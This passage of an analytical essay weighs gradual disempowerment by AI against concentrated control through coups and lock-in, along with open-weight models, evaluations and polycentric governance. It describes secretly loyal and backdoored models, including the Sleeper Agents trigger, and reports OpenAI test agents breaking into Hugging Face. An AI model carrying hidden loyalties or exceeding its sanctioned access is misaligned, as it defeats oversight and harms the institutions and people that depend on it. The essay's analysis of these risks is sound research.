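Kulveit and colleagues compare such a country to a rentier state, one that lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil instead of taxing its people. *The Intelligence Curse* similarly argues that whoever earns money mostly from AI will have little financial reason to invest in people. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, describe two decades of work arguing that states with oil are more likely to be autocratic, have weak bureaucracies, and suffer civil conflict and slow growth. One common explanation, according to *Resources and Responsiveness*, is that a government doesn't need its citizens' consent if it doesn't need to tax them.

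But *Resources and Responsiveness* also finds wide agreement that a country's own institutions are crucial to whether the curse appears. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein cite Norway, whose government has a large oil income and still responds to voters. In *Liberalism Forever*, they also return to Hazem Beblawi's 1987 work on rentier states, which Kulveit and colleagues draw on. Beblawi's argument applies only when the income comes from abroad and few people are involved in collecting it. Taxes on domestic AI companies don't fit that description. If the owners refused to pay or shut down production, the state would lose money, much as it does now when workers strike.

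This is a good objection to the comparison, but it may not help most people much. In the invented country, the owners of five companies could threaten the government in this way, but the 10 million former workers could not. The objection also fits some countries better than others. A country that earned its money by hosting data centres for foreign customers would look rather like an oil state. A country whose workers lost their jobs to foreign AI might have no AI profits to tax, and its citizens couldn't vote in the country that had them.

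Governments can also control oil more easily than AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) describes oil as the easiest industry to tax and says its high initial costs encourage state ownership. An oil field can't move abroad, whereas an AI company may be able to move at least some of its profits. But oil states still need human soldiers, teachers and officials. A state that had automated all of these jobs would depend on its people less than any oil state has.

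*Position* (2026), a paper proposing a "token tax" on AI, claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That looks wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. The Gulf states better illustrate relative disempowerment, since a government can share its wealth fairly generously while giving people little say. The research on oil makes it plausible that governments listen less when they don't need to tax their people, but it doesn't show that an established democracy would stop listening once its revenue came from AI.

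### Why neither more nor less central control solves it

Gradual disempowerment would be one kind of evolutionary future in Assadi's sense, which is a problem for people who want to keep power dispersed. It could happen even if every firm and ministry stayed independent, because each could reasonably decide to hand over a bit more work to AI. Rules against coups or monopolies wouldn't stop it. A single country that held back might also fall behind, so Kulveit and colleagues worry about a world in which the strongest economies are those whose people have the least influence. They call for international coordination.

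A single authority, such as Bostrom's singleton, could stop the race to automate, but this argument counts against it too. It would have no outside competitors, and if AI also ran its economy, police and administration, it would have no practical need for its people. They would then have to rely on its goodwill or on laws it chose to obey.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) examines a similar problem between people and AI. Institutions can protect a weak party by ensuring that the strong one would lose a lot in a conflict. Whether they last depends on how large that loss remains compared with what the strong party can produce. After the weak party loses its leverage, laws still bind the strong one only if someone enforces them, so the outcome depends on what the enforcer wants. A central authority might accept firm limits on its power while it still needed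 its citizens, but nobody knows how long those limits would last after it stopped needing them.

### Whether the process starts with culture

Kulveit and colleagues treat the economy, culture and the state as three systems that weaken each other, without saying which would weaken first. Sahoo (2026) argues in *Memetic Capture* that culture would. People notice when they lose a job or their vote stops mattering, but culture shapes what they want, so if AI changes it they may not feel they have lost anything. Sahoo expects people with altered values to choose different politicians, who then regulate the economy differently and speed up the adoption of AI.

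Sahoo uses "memetic capture" to describe AI displacing people from making, choosing and passing on culture until that culture no longer serves them, and they can't tell that this has happened. The main example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes manipulative persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and those texts became training data for later models. Other companies' models then slipped into a similar persona with a little prompting.

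Sahoo calls this a cultural strain that spread through AI training and not through people, but also reports that people brought out the persona, found it fascinating and publicised it. Kulveit and colleagues, who use the same example, say that it did little actual harm and that companies now usually adjust their models to prevent it. The case shows that AI can help preserve a pattern of behaviour, but also that people noticed one they disliked and acted against it.

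Sahoo also cites social media as evidence, saying that recommendation algorithms have radicalised politics, shifted election results and eroded trust. The two works cited for this date from 2014, too early to document much of what followed, and *Memetic Capture* adds no data of its own. Its formal results describe the policies it proposes, and Sahoo says they are not empirical claims. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), also by Sahoo, names a different "primary mechanism", in which institutions come to see human deliberation as a slow and costly step and remove it. Both ideas could be true, but neither paper has evidence about which comes first.

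The claim that people can't notice the change makes this harder to settle, because both complaints and a lack of complaints would fit the theory. Sahoo does propose a measurable index, which includes the share of people's social time spent with other people rather than AI. If someone spends nine hours a week talking to friends and one hour talking to a chatbot, that share is 90%. To show that culture leads, researchers would have to find that such measures fell before people lost economic or political influence, and that the loss resulted from the fall.

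*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with language models, warns against treating every case of deference as disempowerment, because people can follow good advice and still be able to run their own lives. The paper is more concerned with advice that distorts someone's view of reality or leads to value judgements that aren't really their own. It links this to gradual disempowerment only conditionally. If teams of people and AI produced work that no longer reflected human values, and still outcompeted people working alone, a growing share of important work might go to those teams.

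### Voters, customers and owners

In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib think the whole argument neglects how democracies respond to pressure. Voters don't want to starve, they argue, and if AI displaced most workers, nearly everyone would demand redistribution. This reply goes further than the short one in *How to Count AIs* (2026), where they and Yonathan Arbel mainly argue that people would keep the power to vote and regulate.

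Redistribution would also keep people important as customers, they argue. If half of all income goes to ordinary people, firms have to compete for that half, even if machines make everything they sell. People could spend some of the money on shares in AI companies, which would spread ownership and make the state depend on many owners. This is a strong answer to the claim that markets would inevitably turn away from human wants, but it assumes that the state keeps redistributing, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt.

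Goldstein and Salib give a reason to expect redistribution in a democracy, because leaders there need majority support. Even if one private company owned all AI labour, a politician could win votes by taxing the company heavily or taking it over, and sharing out the proceeds. They expect this to be stable as long as a small minority of voters produces most of the wealth. On their view, concentrated ownership makes redistribution easier because fewer people lose from it.

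That is probably right while elections are fair and the police obey the winner. If the company also supplied the AI that ran the police, the courts or the news, it would have other ways to resist. Elsewhere in the paper, Goldstein and Salib consider whether AI could make a government safe from revolt. They suggest that new technology might also give citizens more dangerous weapons, and that AI agents might have their own goals, which could bring them into conflict with leaders, though neither possibility is very reassuring for people who rely on voting.

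Goldstein and Salib also doubt that wages must collapse. Even if AI could do every job better, it might be too valuable elsewhere to use for all of them. Suppose AI needs six minutes of computing time to do an hour of bookkeeping. If that computing time could earn 500 an hour designing drugs, using it for the bookkeeping costs 50, and a person who charges 40 gets the work. If the drug work runs out and computing time is worth only 50 an hour, the same bookkeeping costs 5, and the person loses the job or takes a huge pay cut. Goldstein and Salib accept that wages could go either way. People would also be in trouble if the main limit on AI were something people need to live, such as land or energy.

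### Whether people would let it happen

Another reply, from Jedlička (2026) in *Why do we need social singularity?*, is that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse and leave out public resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, the Writers Guild of America demanded protective rules on AI, and others have gone on hunger strike against AI development or tried to sabotage training data. The workers now at risk are often highly skilled, which may help them organise.

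Jedlička thinks the expectation of powerful AI could change society before the technology arrives. He calls this a social singularity, the point at which people's reactions become strong enough to change how AI is built, used or governed. A prediction of disempowerment could then turn out wrong because it alarmed people into acting. He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers, and China's Communist Party keeps tight control over the economy, so he doubts that people would lose power in the same way worldwide.

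His criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues discuss taxes, limits on AI and cultural norms that could slow the process. They expect competition to weaken these. His historical examples show that people resist, but he admits that machine-breaking often had little lasting effect. Resistance also works better while workers are hard to replace. A writers' strike puts pressure on studios only while they still need the writers' scripts, so a movement that formed ten years after AI replaced the writers would have to rely on votes or public sympathy. *Position* gives a similar reason for passing AI taxes early, before governments lose their incentive to do so.

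Differences between countries help only if the more careful ones can keep up or safely fall behind. Jedlička concedes that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before a sudden revolt, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order.

### What data on work can show

In the 2026 Chamber of Commerce survey, AI mostly helped small-business workers with their work and seldom did it without them. But a survey of workers can't include people employers didn't hire because software now does a beginner's tasks. Counts of firms that use AI can't show these hiring decisions either.

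Employment and wage figures come closer, but they are easy to misread. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first as automation spreads, then collapse shortly before it is complete. Good wage growth now would therefore be consistent with both their account and a more optimistic one. Job losses in a few occupations wouldn't prove them right either, because earlier technologies also destroyed jobs and people moved into new ones.

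A lasting fall in labour's share of national income would be better evidence, especially if wages also supplied a smaller share of tax revenue. That would show that the economy and the state depended less on people's work, which is the argument's premise, but not that governments had stopped serving people. The best evidence for Goldstein and Salib would be a country where wage taxes had shrunk to almost nothing and elections still changed what the government did.

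## The case that concentrated control is the greater danger

If governments stop needing people, including soldiers and officials who can refuse orders, it also becomes easier for someone to seize power deliberately. In August 1991, senior Soviet officials, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB, detained President Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. The KGB's Alpha unit would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. AI could remove the need for soldiers who might refuse such orders, and some writers fear that a tyranny built with AI might never end. They worry more about Bostrom's singleton than about the competition it would control.

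### How a small group could seize power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, describe how a few people, or even one, could seize power in an established democracy. In the simplest case, a head of state or military commander could replace human staff with AI systems that obey only them. Each replacement could look like ordinary modernisation.

Suppose a coup needs 20 commanders, each with a 10% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 go along is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12%. If copies of one AI model command the 20 units instead, they will probably all do the same thing, and the plotter can privately find out beforehand what they will do. But a model that reliably refused illegal orders would refuse them in all 20 units, so the danger depends a lot on who trains the model and who can check the result.

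Someone inside an AI company could also train a model to be secretly loyal to them. The model would pass the army's tests and act on that loyalty later. Once AI did most of the work of building new AI, such a model could pass its loyalty on to its successors. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) demonstrated a small version of the problem with a model that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. The researchers knew what triggered it because they had trained it into the model themselves, but an outside inspector would not know.

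Or the people running the leading AI project could keep its best model to themselves and use it to plan, persuade, hack and design weapons, with no rival able to match them.

Davidson and colleagues want developers to train models not to help with coups, let outside groups check models for hidden loyalties, and share their strongest systems with several independent bodies. They want governments to buy military AI from more than one supplier, make sure that no single person commands enough of it to stage a coup, and avoid merging AI development into one central project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks. This exception leaves room for disagreement, since anyone who accepts Bostrom's argument will think such risks exist.

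A 2026 dispute suggests that a supplier's refusal gives people only limited protection. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in February after a fight over using Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. A company can still object, much as an officer can, but the government can then turn to a competitor. Having several suppliers makes it harder for one company to plant a hidden loyalty throughout an army, but it also makes it easier for the government to get around a company that refuses. That problem calls for laws that bind the government as a buyer.

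### Why such rule might not end

The economist Bryan Caplan asked in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) why the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century ended. Nazi Germany lost a war. The Soviet Union and China became less brutal after Stalin and Mao died and their successors changed course. People in these regimes could also compare their lives with those of people in freer and richer countries. A world government would have no such neighbours, and Caplan thought new technology might solve the problem of succession too, for example by extending a leader's life.

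Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and last for at least a thousand. His estimate was 0.1% if the number of independent countries didn't fall, and 25% if it fell to one. Caplan called these guesses, and he made them before modern AI, but they show how strongly he thought the danger depended on whether any country remained outside the regime.

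*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) explains how AGI that can restore its earlier goals, as Assadi describes, could replace succession altogether. A regime's founders would record their goals in detail and store AI systems that could interpret those goals and apply them to unforeseen cases.

Keeping copies in many places would protect the record itself. Suppose each of five copies has an independent 1% chance of containing an error in a particular passage. If the regime always follows the majority, at least three copies must be wrong at once to mislead it, and the chance of that is about 1 in 100,000. More copies, checked and repaired often, would lower that chance further.

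Finnveden and colleagues conclude that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and enabled it to defend itself, it could last for millions of years and perhaps trillions. Their conclusion assumes AGI that reliably pursues the goals it is given. They don't claim that those goals would be tyrannical. The same institution could preserve a bill of rights, but its founders would have to get the goals right the first time.

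Lock-in is a strong reason to be careful about creating a singleton, since people have usually been able to outlive a bad government. But extinction is permanent too, so someone who thinks dispersed control makes it much more likely could accept everything Caplan and Finnveden et al. say and still prefer a central authority.

### Costs that don't require a tyrant

Even a well-meaning central authority is an attractive target for lobbying. If one body makes the final rules on AI, every company lobbies the same few officials, and a company that wins them over changes the rules for everybody. News Anyway reports that Anthropic spent more on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. This suggests that decisions in Washington matter a lot to an AI company, though it doesn't show that the spending influenced any of them. With many rule-makers, a company has to persuade more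 people, although it can also move to whichever place has the weakest rules.

When everyone relies on a single supplier, they can also all lose the service at once. Axios reports that US export controls took Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks in the summer of 2026. Customers who had an alternative could switch.

Suppose any supplier has a 2% chance each year of a failure like this. A country with one supplier has a 2% chance of losing everything at once. With five independent suppliers, the chance of losing all five in the same year is about 3 in a billion, but the chance of losing at least one is almost 10%. Having more suppliers therefore makes failures more common but much less serious. But if the five suppliers all depend on the same data centres, they may well fail together.

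Mistakes can last longer when there is no other approach to compare results with. A national benefits agency's AI might wrongly reject one valid claim in 20, and each rejected applicant would see only their own refusal. If regions used different models instead, and one approved many more people in similar circumstances than another, an auditor would have a reason to investigate. This only works if the regions publish their results and their models don't share the same fault.

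### The case for many AIs

Naam (2026) considers concentrated power the greatest risk from AI, and argues in *Plural AI* for giving as many people as possible access to many different models. Ramez Naam is a computer scientist and novelist who was born under a dictatorship in Egypt and left at three. He compares AI to the printing press and the internet, and rejects the comparison with nuclear weapons. In 1501 Pope Alexander VI warned that printing could spread evil books as well as useful ones, and concluded that the presses had to be fully controlled. Naam thinks the Pope was right to fear for the Church, but not for the world.

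Naam considers several competing companies with closed models much safer than one company. He sees open models as a further safeguard but doesn't think every model has to be open. He would also like AIs from different developers to check one another. That could help with hidden loyalties, because a competitor's model is less likely to share them.

The earlier essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) adds that limits on sharing models wouldn't stop people who can afford to train their own or are willing to steal one. The most powerful technology might then belong only to the very rich and the unscrupulous.

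In Naam, in *Two AI futures to choose from*, the burden of proof falls on those who want a singleton.

He says that fear of runaway AI comes mostly from thought experiments, while fear of concentrated power rests on more than a century of history. The history is less decisive than he suggests, because nobody has lived under a singleton and earlier technologies such as the printing press couldn't act on their own. Waiting for very strong evidence is also a poor policy when the danger might kill everyone. But he is right that people who ask for exclusive control of a technology are often the ones who describe it as too dangerous to share.

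Naam says he would change his mind if he believed that an AI model "by itself" could pose a material extinction risk. He doesn't say what observation would convince him. A terrorist who used AI to make a virus might not count, since a human would have been involved. A model that dangerous by itself would still be dangerous under a single owner, so the discovery would be at least as much a reason not to build it as a reason to centralise control of it.

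Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is less confident that wide access will favour defenders without help. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he proposes defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, which means speeding up technologies that make defence easier. Better air filters protect people from a virus regardless of who made it. Mathematical proofs can rule out certain flaws in software. A social media site can hold back a correction until users who normally disagree with each other find it helpful. None of these tools requires an authority to decide who the good people are.

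If d/acc worked, it would provide the strong defensive advantage that Assadi lists as one of three ways to avoid an evolutionary future. But much of the benefit of the air filters goes to people who didn't pay for them, so a market will probably produce too few.

In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin also suggests building AI chips that stop working unless several international bodies approve them every week. In a crisis, withholding approval could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. The approval would cover all the chips or none, so the bodies couldn't use it to favour one company. Buterin advocates decentralisation, but he thinks this global power may be needed. It is much narrower than the power a world government would have.

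### Kimi K3 and the open-weights letter

This disagreement became a lobbying fight in July 2026. On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, an open-weight model. Developers of such models publish the trained parameters, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, so that others can download, run and alter it. Kimi (2026) claimed frontier-level performance but conceded that K3 trailed two closed models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) cautioned that early benchmarks might overstate how reliably K3 did real work.

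Moonshot published Kimi K3's parameters on 27 July. They take up 1.56 terabytes, according to *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026), and Kimi recommends running the model on at least 64 specialised chips. Few households could do that, so most people would still rent the model from a company with a data centre. But they could choose between companies, and Moonshot could no longer take the model away from all of them.

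The launch alarmed investors and led policymakers in Washington to raise the possibility of a crackdown on Chinese AI. A week later, Nvidia and Microsoft led a group of companies urging the government to promote open-weight models (Shepard, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*). In their letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), the signatories argue that open models increase competition, free customers from depending on one supplier and let many researchers look for faults. They warn that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". They also admit that developers lose control of a model once they publish it, and that altered versions are hard to trace.

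More than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August, including Google and OpenAI, which mainly sell closed models. Anthropic was the only leading AI developer that declined. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said it would be "very, very bad" for one company or government to control AI, though News Anyway points out that his company keeps its models proprietary. Commercial interest may partly explain the companies' positions, since Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. These interests are a reason to check both sides' arguments, but they don't make either side wrong.

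Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that his company had never called for a ban, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). In his post for Anthropic, he calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He, too, fears concentrated power, but mainly power held by authoritarian governments, which might use AI to gain permanent military superiority or repress their own people. He suggests that the most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret and gave only to its army and security services. Banning American firms from using Chinese open models would not prevent this.

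Amodei would restrict chip sales to China and act against industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of someone else's. He also wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly proposes that how openly a model is released should depend on how safe it has proved to be. Either plan would leave many companies building and using AI, but a regulator would need the power to stop a release. Amodei thinks testing would have to be global to work, and hopes that China would cooperate against biological weapons out of self-interest.

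### What makes attack or defence easier

Amodei and the signatories disagree most directly about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Having five suppliers instead of one made a total failure less likely but made it more likely that at least one would fail. Similarly, as more people hold a powerful model, it becomes harder for one of them to dominate the rest, but more likely that at least one will use it to do harm. How bad that harm would be depends on whether the others can protect themselves in time.

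Software defenders can search their own programs for flaws with the same AI an attacker would use, and once they have written a fix, copying it costs almost nothing. But an attacker needs only one unfixed flaw. Naam thinks defence has the advantage in the long run, yet expects intrusions to get worse at first, because attackers adapt faster than organisations update their systems.

Biological attacks could be much harder to defend against. Amodei worries that a capable model might help someone quickly make a virus able to cause a pandemic, while developing and delivering a defence would take years even in the best case. Factories have to produce every dose of a vaccine, and people have to receive it. He thinks testing should settle whether this worry is justified.

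| | Flaw in common software | New pandemic virus |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of copying the remedy | Almost nothing | Factories must make each dose |
| Main source of delay | Owners who don't install updates | Development, production and delivery |
| Chance to prepare beforehand | Defenders can find and fix the flaw first | Air filters and stockpiles help, but a vaccine may have to wait for the virus |
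| Recovery | Often possible from backups | Impossible for those who die |

Arguments from one column therefore don't easily apply to the other. A person could reasonably support open release of a model that is good at hacking and oppose it for one that is good at designing biological viruses, although a single model may be good at both.

### What tests of hacking show

The UK's AI Security Institute compared open and closed models on specific hacking tasks and in simulated networks. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, the open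 models were also much cheaper to run, and users could easily get around their safeguards.

The lag between closed and open models gives defenders a head start if they can use the closed models. Suppose a hospital needs eight months to find and fix the flaws that a new closed model could exploit. It would be ready for an equally capable open model released after nine months, but a release after five would give attackers three months to use the model. AISI warns that defenders are getting less time to prepare. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues more optimistically that a lag of about six months would give developers of closed models time to raise the alarm and plan a response, and that defenders would still have the advantage afterwards.

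A separate test of Kimi K3 by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, seems to support the opposite conclusion. They used 41 flaws found in Chrome's V8 engine after 2023 to see how far each model could get towards a working attack. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models. K3 also helped with attacks without objecting.

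The two results are compatible because a short delay can still mean a large difference in ability. If the best models' abilities doubled every four months, a model six months behind would be only about a third as capable. The tests also differed in their tasks and models. AISI did not tune its setup to get the best out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

Neither test measured how many attacks happen or how much damage they do. Defenders could reduce both by using the same models, and a simulated network can't show whether a real hospital would install an update. Supporters of open release can fairly say that the most capable hacking tools are still closed. Their opponents can say that the delay has shortened, that open models' safeguards did little, and that no one can withdraw a released model if the release goes badly.

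Keeping models closed doesn't keep them away from attackers. Naam says that many current attacks come from people who trick closed commercial models into ignoring their safeguards. The programmer antirez considers open weights the mildest of the AI risks, and expects the first serious accident to start inside a leading lab while it tests a new model. He cites an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, found that about 700 agents took part. The incident supports his claim that closed labs can cause harm even when no open model is involved. It doesn't show that open models are safe, because someone who downloaded an equally capable one could run it with no one watching.

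### What a laboratory trial shows about biology

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that AI models outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended biology questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. But a beginner with good instructions may still fail in the lab, so it is more useful to ask whether AI helps people do the experiments.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial of this with 153 novices, run from June to August 2025. One group could use AI models and the other had only the internet. Both attempted laboratory tasks that together represented the steps of producing a virus. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the whole sequence, compared with 6.6% in the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

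The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of those differences was statistically significant. In cell culture, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. In an analysis they added afterwards, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have been anything from a moderate hindrance to a large benefit.

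Naam's side can infer that high scores on written tests overstated how much AI helped beginners in mid-2025. This is real evidence against the idea that a chatbot had already made anyone a capable virologist. But only about nine people in the trial finished the sequence, so it could have missed even a doubling of the success rate. The trial is also weak evidence about trained biologists, who may gain more from AI because they can already do the practical work. And an average can hide the rare person who succeeds, whom a society worried about pandemics has to care about.

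Models have also improved since the trial. AISI estimates that open models generally lag closed ones by four to eight months. If the same lag applies in biology, the trial roughly shows how much open models could help by early 2026, but it is much weaker evidence about Kimi K3.

Amodei wants rigorous tests before release, but the trial took three months to run and its results appeared about half a year later, by which time newer models were available. A company with a closed model could limit access while it waited for results and withdraw the model if they were bad, but a company that publishes its model's parameters has to decide whether to release them before it sees the results.

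## The case for many centres of power under common rules

Germany divides power among several bodies that all follow one constitution. Its constitutional court can strike down laws, its sixteen states run their own schools and police, and the chancellor can't tell the central bank where to set interest rates. Advocates of polycentric governance think a society that relies on AI could work in a similar way. They say it doesn't have to choose between one controller and none, because most free countries already divide power among many bodies under common rules.

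### A corridor between two kinds of state

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue in *The Narrow Corridor* (2019) that liberty survives only in a corridor where the state is capable and society is organised enough to push back. The corridor lies between two conditions that they name after Thomas Hobbes's term for the state, Leviathan. An absent Leviathan is too weak to keep order or protect anyone's rights, while a despotic Leviathan is too strong for the people it rules to restrain.

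*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) explains why few countries maintain a balance of power between officials and citizens' groups. Both sides keep trying to gain power, so the balance never settles. The right balance also differs between countries, which makes it hard to copy, and new technology can strengthen one side faster than the other can respond.

AI could strengthen the state or weaken it. In 2022 Tesla had to recall self-driving software that rolled through stop signs at empty junctions, which it had learned from human drivers. Police officers usually let those drivers off, but a state with AI watching every junction could punish every such offence, and it could follow its critics just as closely. If people and companies get capable AI before tax offices and courts do, however, they could hide income, invent identities and overwhelm officials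 with paperwork until the state could hardly govern.

A country might have both problems at once, watching its poorest citizens closely while failing to tax the company that supplies the software. The image of a corridor makes this easy to miss because it uses a single line from weak to strong. It is also easier to apply to the past than to the future, since nobody can say beforehand how much surveillance would push a given country out of the corridor.

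### An official's decision, an agency and a vote

Bullock and colleagues look for these dangers at three levels of government, starting with the decisions of individual officials. They give the example of the US tax agency, which audits at a high rate people who claim a tax credit for low earners, and this disproportionately affects Black single mothers. The rate is high partly because these tax returns are simple enough for rule-following software to open an audit automatically. More capable AI could recognise harmless discrepancies and make sense of the complicated returns of the rich. That would make enforcement fairer, provided the agency used it on the rich.

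The structure of an agency also limits what its head can do. In an ordinary benefits office, a minister who wants to refuse valid claims from one region needs hundreds of caseworkers to comply, and one of them may call a newspaper. In what scholars call a system-level bureaucracy, decisions are central and routine, and few or no caseworkers remain. If one AI system handled every claim by running copies of itself, the minister would need to change only one instruction. Bullock and colleagues think this concentration of control may be the most important danger inside government. An agency could instead assign separate AI agents to separate offices, but that would disperse power only if different people controlled the agents.

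Their example for democratic feedback is the digital twin, an AI system that imitates a citizen's political views and answers on their behalf. They suggest that a twin that was right 99% of the time could reasonably stand in for someone who had no time to study a question. In a country of 10 million voters, such twins would get 100,000 people's views wrong on each question. Random errors would mostly cancel out, but errors that all favoured one side in a yes-or-no vote would change the margin by 200,000. Researchers have so far tested only much cruder versions.

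Bullock and colleagues recommend better privacy technology, human oversight of AI officials, and local experiments before wider use. These measures are sensible, but they mostly rely on the state to limit itself. If the corridor theory is right, people outside the state also need enough power to insist on them.

### Do the arguments for markets and democracy survive?

Goldstein and Salib are more confident that existing institutions can cope. In *Liberalism Forever*, they identify the assumptions behind the standard arguments for markets and democracy, and ask whether advanced AI, very fast growth or the settlement of space would make those assumptions false. They conclude that most of the arguments would still hold and some would get stronger. Institutions may have to change radically, but they would still be markets and democracies.

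Goldstein and Salib compare today's pessimists to Karl Marx, who they say failed to foresee how institutions would respond to industrialisation. Marx correctly saw that it could push down wages and concentrate wealth, and he predicted a crisis that would require a new kind of society. Instead, wages rose far above the levels of his time and democracies built welfare states. His mistake is a good reason to distrust forecasts that assume institutions won't change. But it is only one failed forecast, and the recovery was not assured. Germany and Italy were industrial countries with elected parliaments, and both became dictatorships between the world wars.

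Supporters of many centres of power respond to the worry about monopoly by arguing that an early lead rarely lasts. Standard Oil and US Steel once had enormous advantages, but neither dominates its market today. An owner who hoards a resource gives everyone else a reason to invent a substitute, and a democracy can break up a company that becomes too powerful, as the United States did with Standard Oil. This argument is persuasive as long as rivals can catch up. If a company's AI speeds up its own improvement, as in Forethought's scenario of a runaway lead, a substitute may always arrive too late. A breakup might also be too slow, since the government's case against Standard Oil lasted from 1906 to 1911, which would be a very long time in AI.

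They expect AI to help with externalities, the harms or benefits that a deal has for people outside it. Suppose a factory saves 50,000 a year by polluting, and each of its 1,000 neighbours suffers harm worth 100. The neighbours could pay the factory to stop and still be better off. But if negotiating costs each household 80, the total of 80,000 exceeds the 50,000 gain from stopping the pollution. AI agents that negotiated for 1 per household would make the deal worthwhile, although each neighbour might still hope that the others would pay.

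Goldstein and Salib add that harmful externalities are almost always local, while externalities that reach everyone, such as scientific discoveries, are mostly good. Carbon emissions and pandemic viruses are exceptions, and Bostrom thinks these cases may require global authority. Nobody can negotiate with a terrorist's future victims beforehand or collect enough damages from the terrorist afterwards.

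(They also defend prices against planning by AI, an argument the next section examines.)

### What elections do for the people who lose from AI

One argument for democracy depends on how many supporters a leader needs. If the leader of a country of a million people has 100 million to spend, a dictator who needs 1,000 supporters can pay each of them 100,000, while an elected leader who needs 500,000 votes can pay only 200 per voter. Suppose a clean water supply costs the same amount and is worth 500 to each resident. The elected leader then does better by building it, while the dictator still does better by paying cash. AI doesn't obviously change this, as long as elections still decide who leads.

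Goldstein and Salib concede that AI could weaken another argument, which is that large electorates can pool what many people know. If AI makes everyone's predictions very accurate, pooling adds less. They put more weight on the ability to correct mistakes. Voters can do this without knowing the best policy in advance, because they only have to notice that things are going badly and remove the government.

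Elections are better at correcting mistakes that many voters can see, as two British cases show. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) describes how the government used an algorithm to assign school-leaving grades after it cancelled the 2020 exams because of the pandemic. The algorithm marked down students from disadvantaged schools, and after a public outcry the government switched to teachers' assessments. In the other case, a system for detecting welfare fraud wrongly flagged about 200,000 legitimate claims, and claimants had no real way to contest the result. Criticism eventually led officials to pause parts of the system. The students all got their results on the same day and could compare them with what their teachers expected, whereas each claimant saw only their own case.

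Goldstein and Salib also doubt the danger of permanent lock-in. The institution that Finnveden and colleagues describe would need uncontested military and economic power, which nobody has ever had, and Goldstein and Salib see no reason why many independent groups would agree to create it. This is a strong argument for keeping power divided, but it doesn't help much against the coups that Davidson and colleagues describe, since a coup doesn't need other groups to agree.

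### AI voters who can be copied

Giving AI agents the vote would create a new problem for democracy. Parents have little control over how their children vote, whereas a developer can shape an AI agent's preferences and then copy it cheaply. Suppose a country with 10 million human voters gives every AI agent a vote, and an agent costs $100 to create and run. Anyone with $1 billion could then control as many votes as all the human voters combined.

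Goldstein and Salib suggest denying the vote to AI agents that merely do what their owners want, because the owners already have a vote. For agents with preferences of their own, a country could cap their combined share of the vote, limit copying, or require new agents' political views to vary at random. It could also require new agents to hold basic liberal values. Most of these rules would probably have to be in the constitution, so that a temporary majority couldn't remove them.

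A cap is the simplest of these. If AI votes were capped at 10% of the total, adding a million agents would dilute the votes of other AIs but not those of humans. Whoever made the most agents could still control that 10%, which is enough to decide many elections. The other rules need an official who can tell whether an agent has its own preferences, and a developer could train an agent to pass that test. Requiring liberal values would also give a kind of central control to whoever writes the list of values. Denying AI agents the vote would avoid these problems. Goldstein and Salib leave the choice open, partly because it depends on whether AIs will have wellbeing that matters morally.

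### How communities shared resources without an owner

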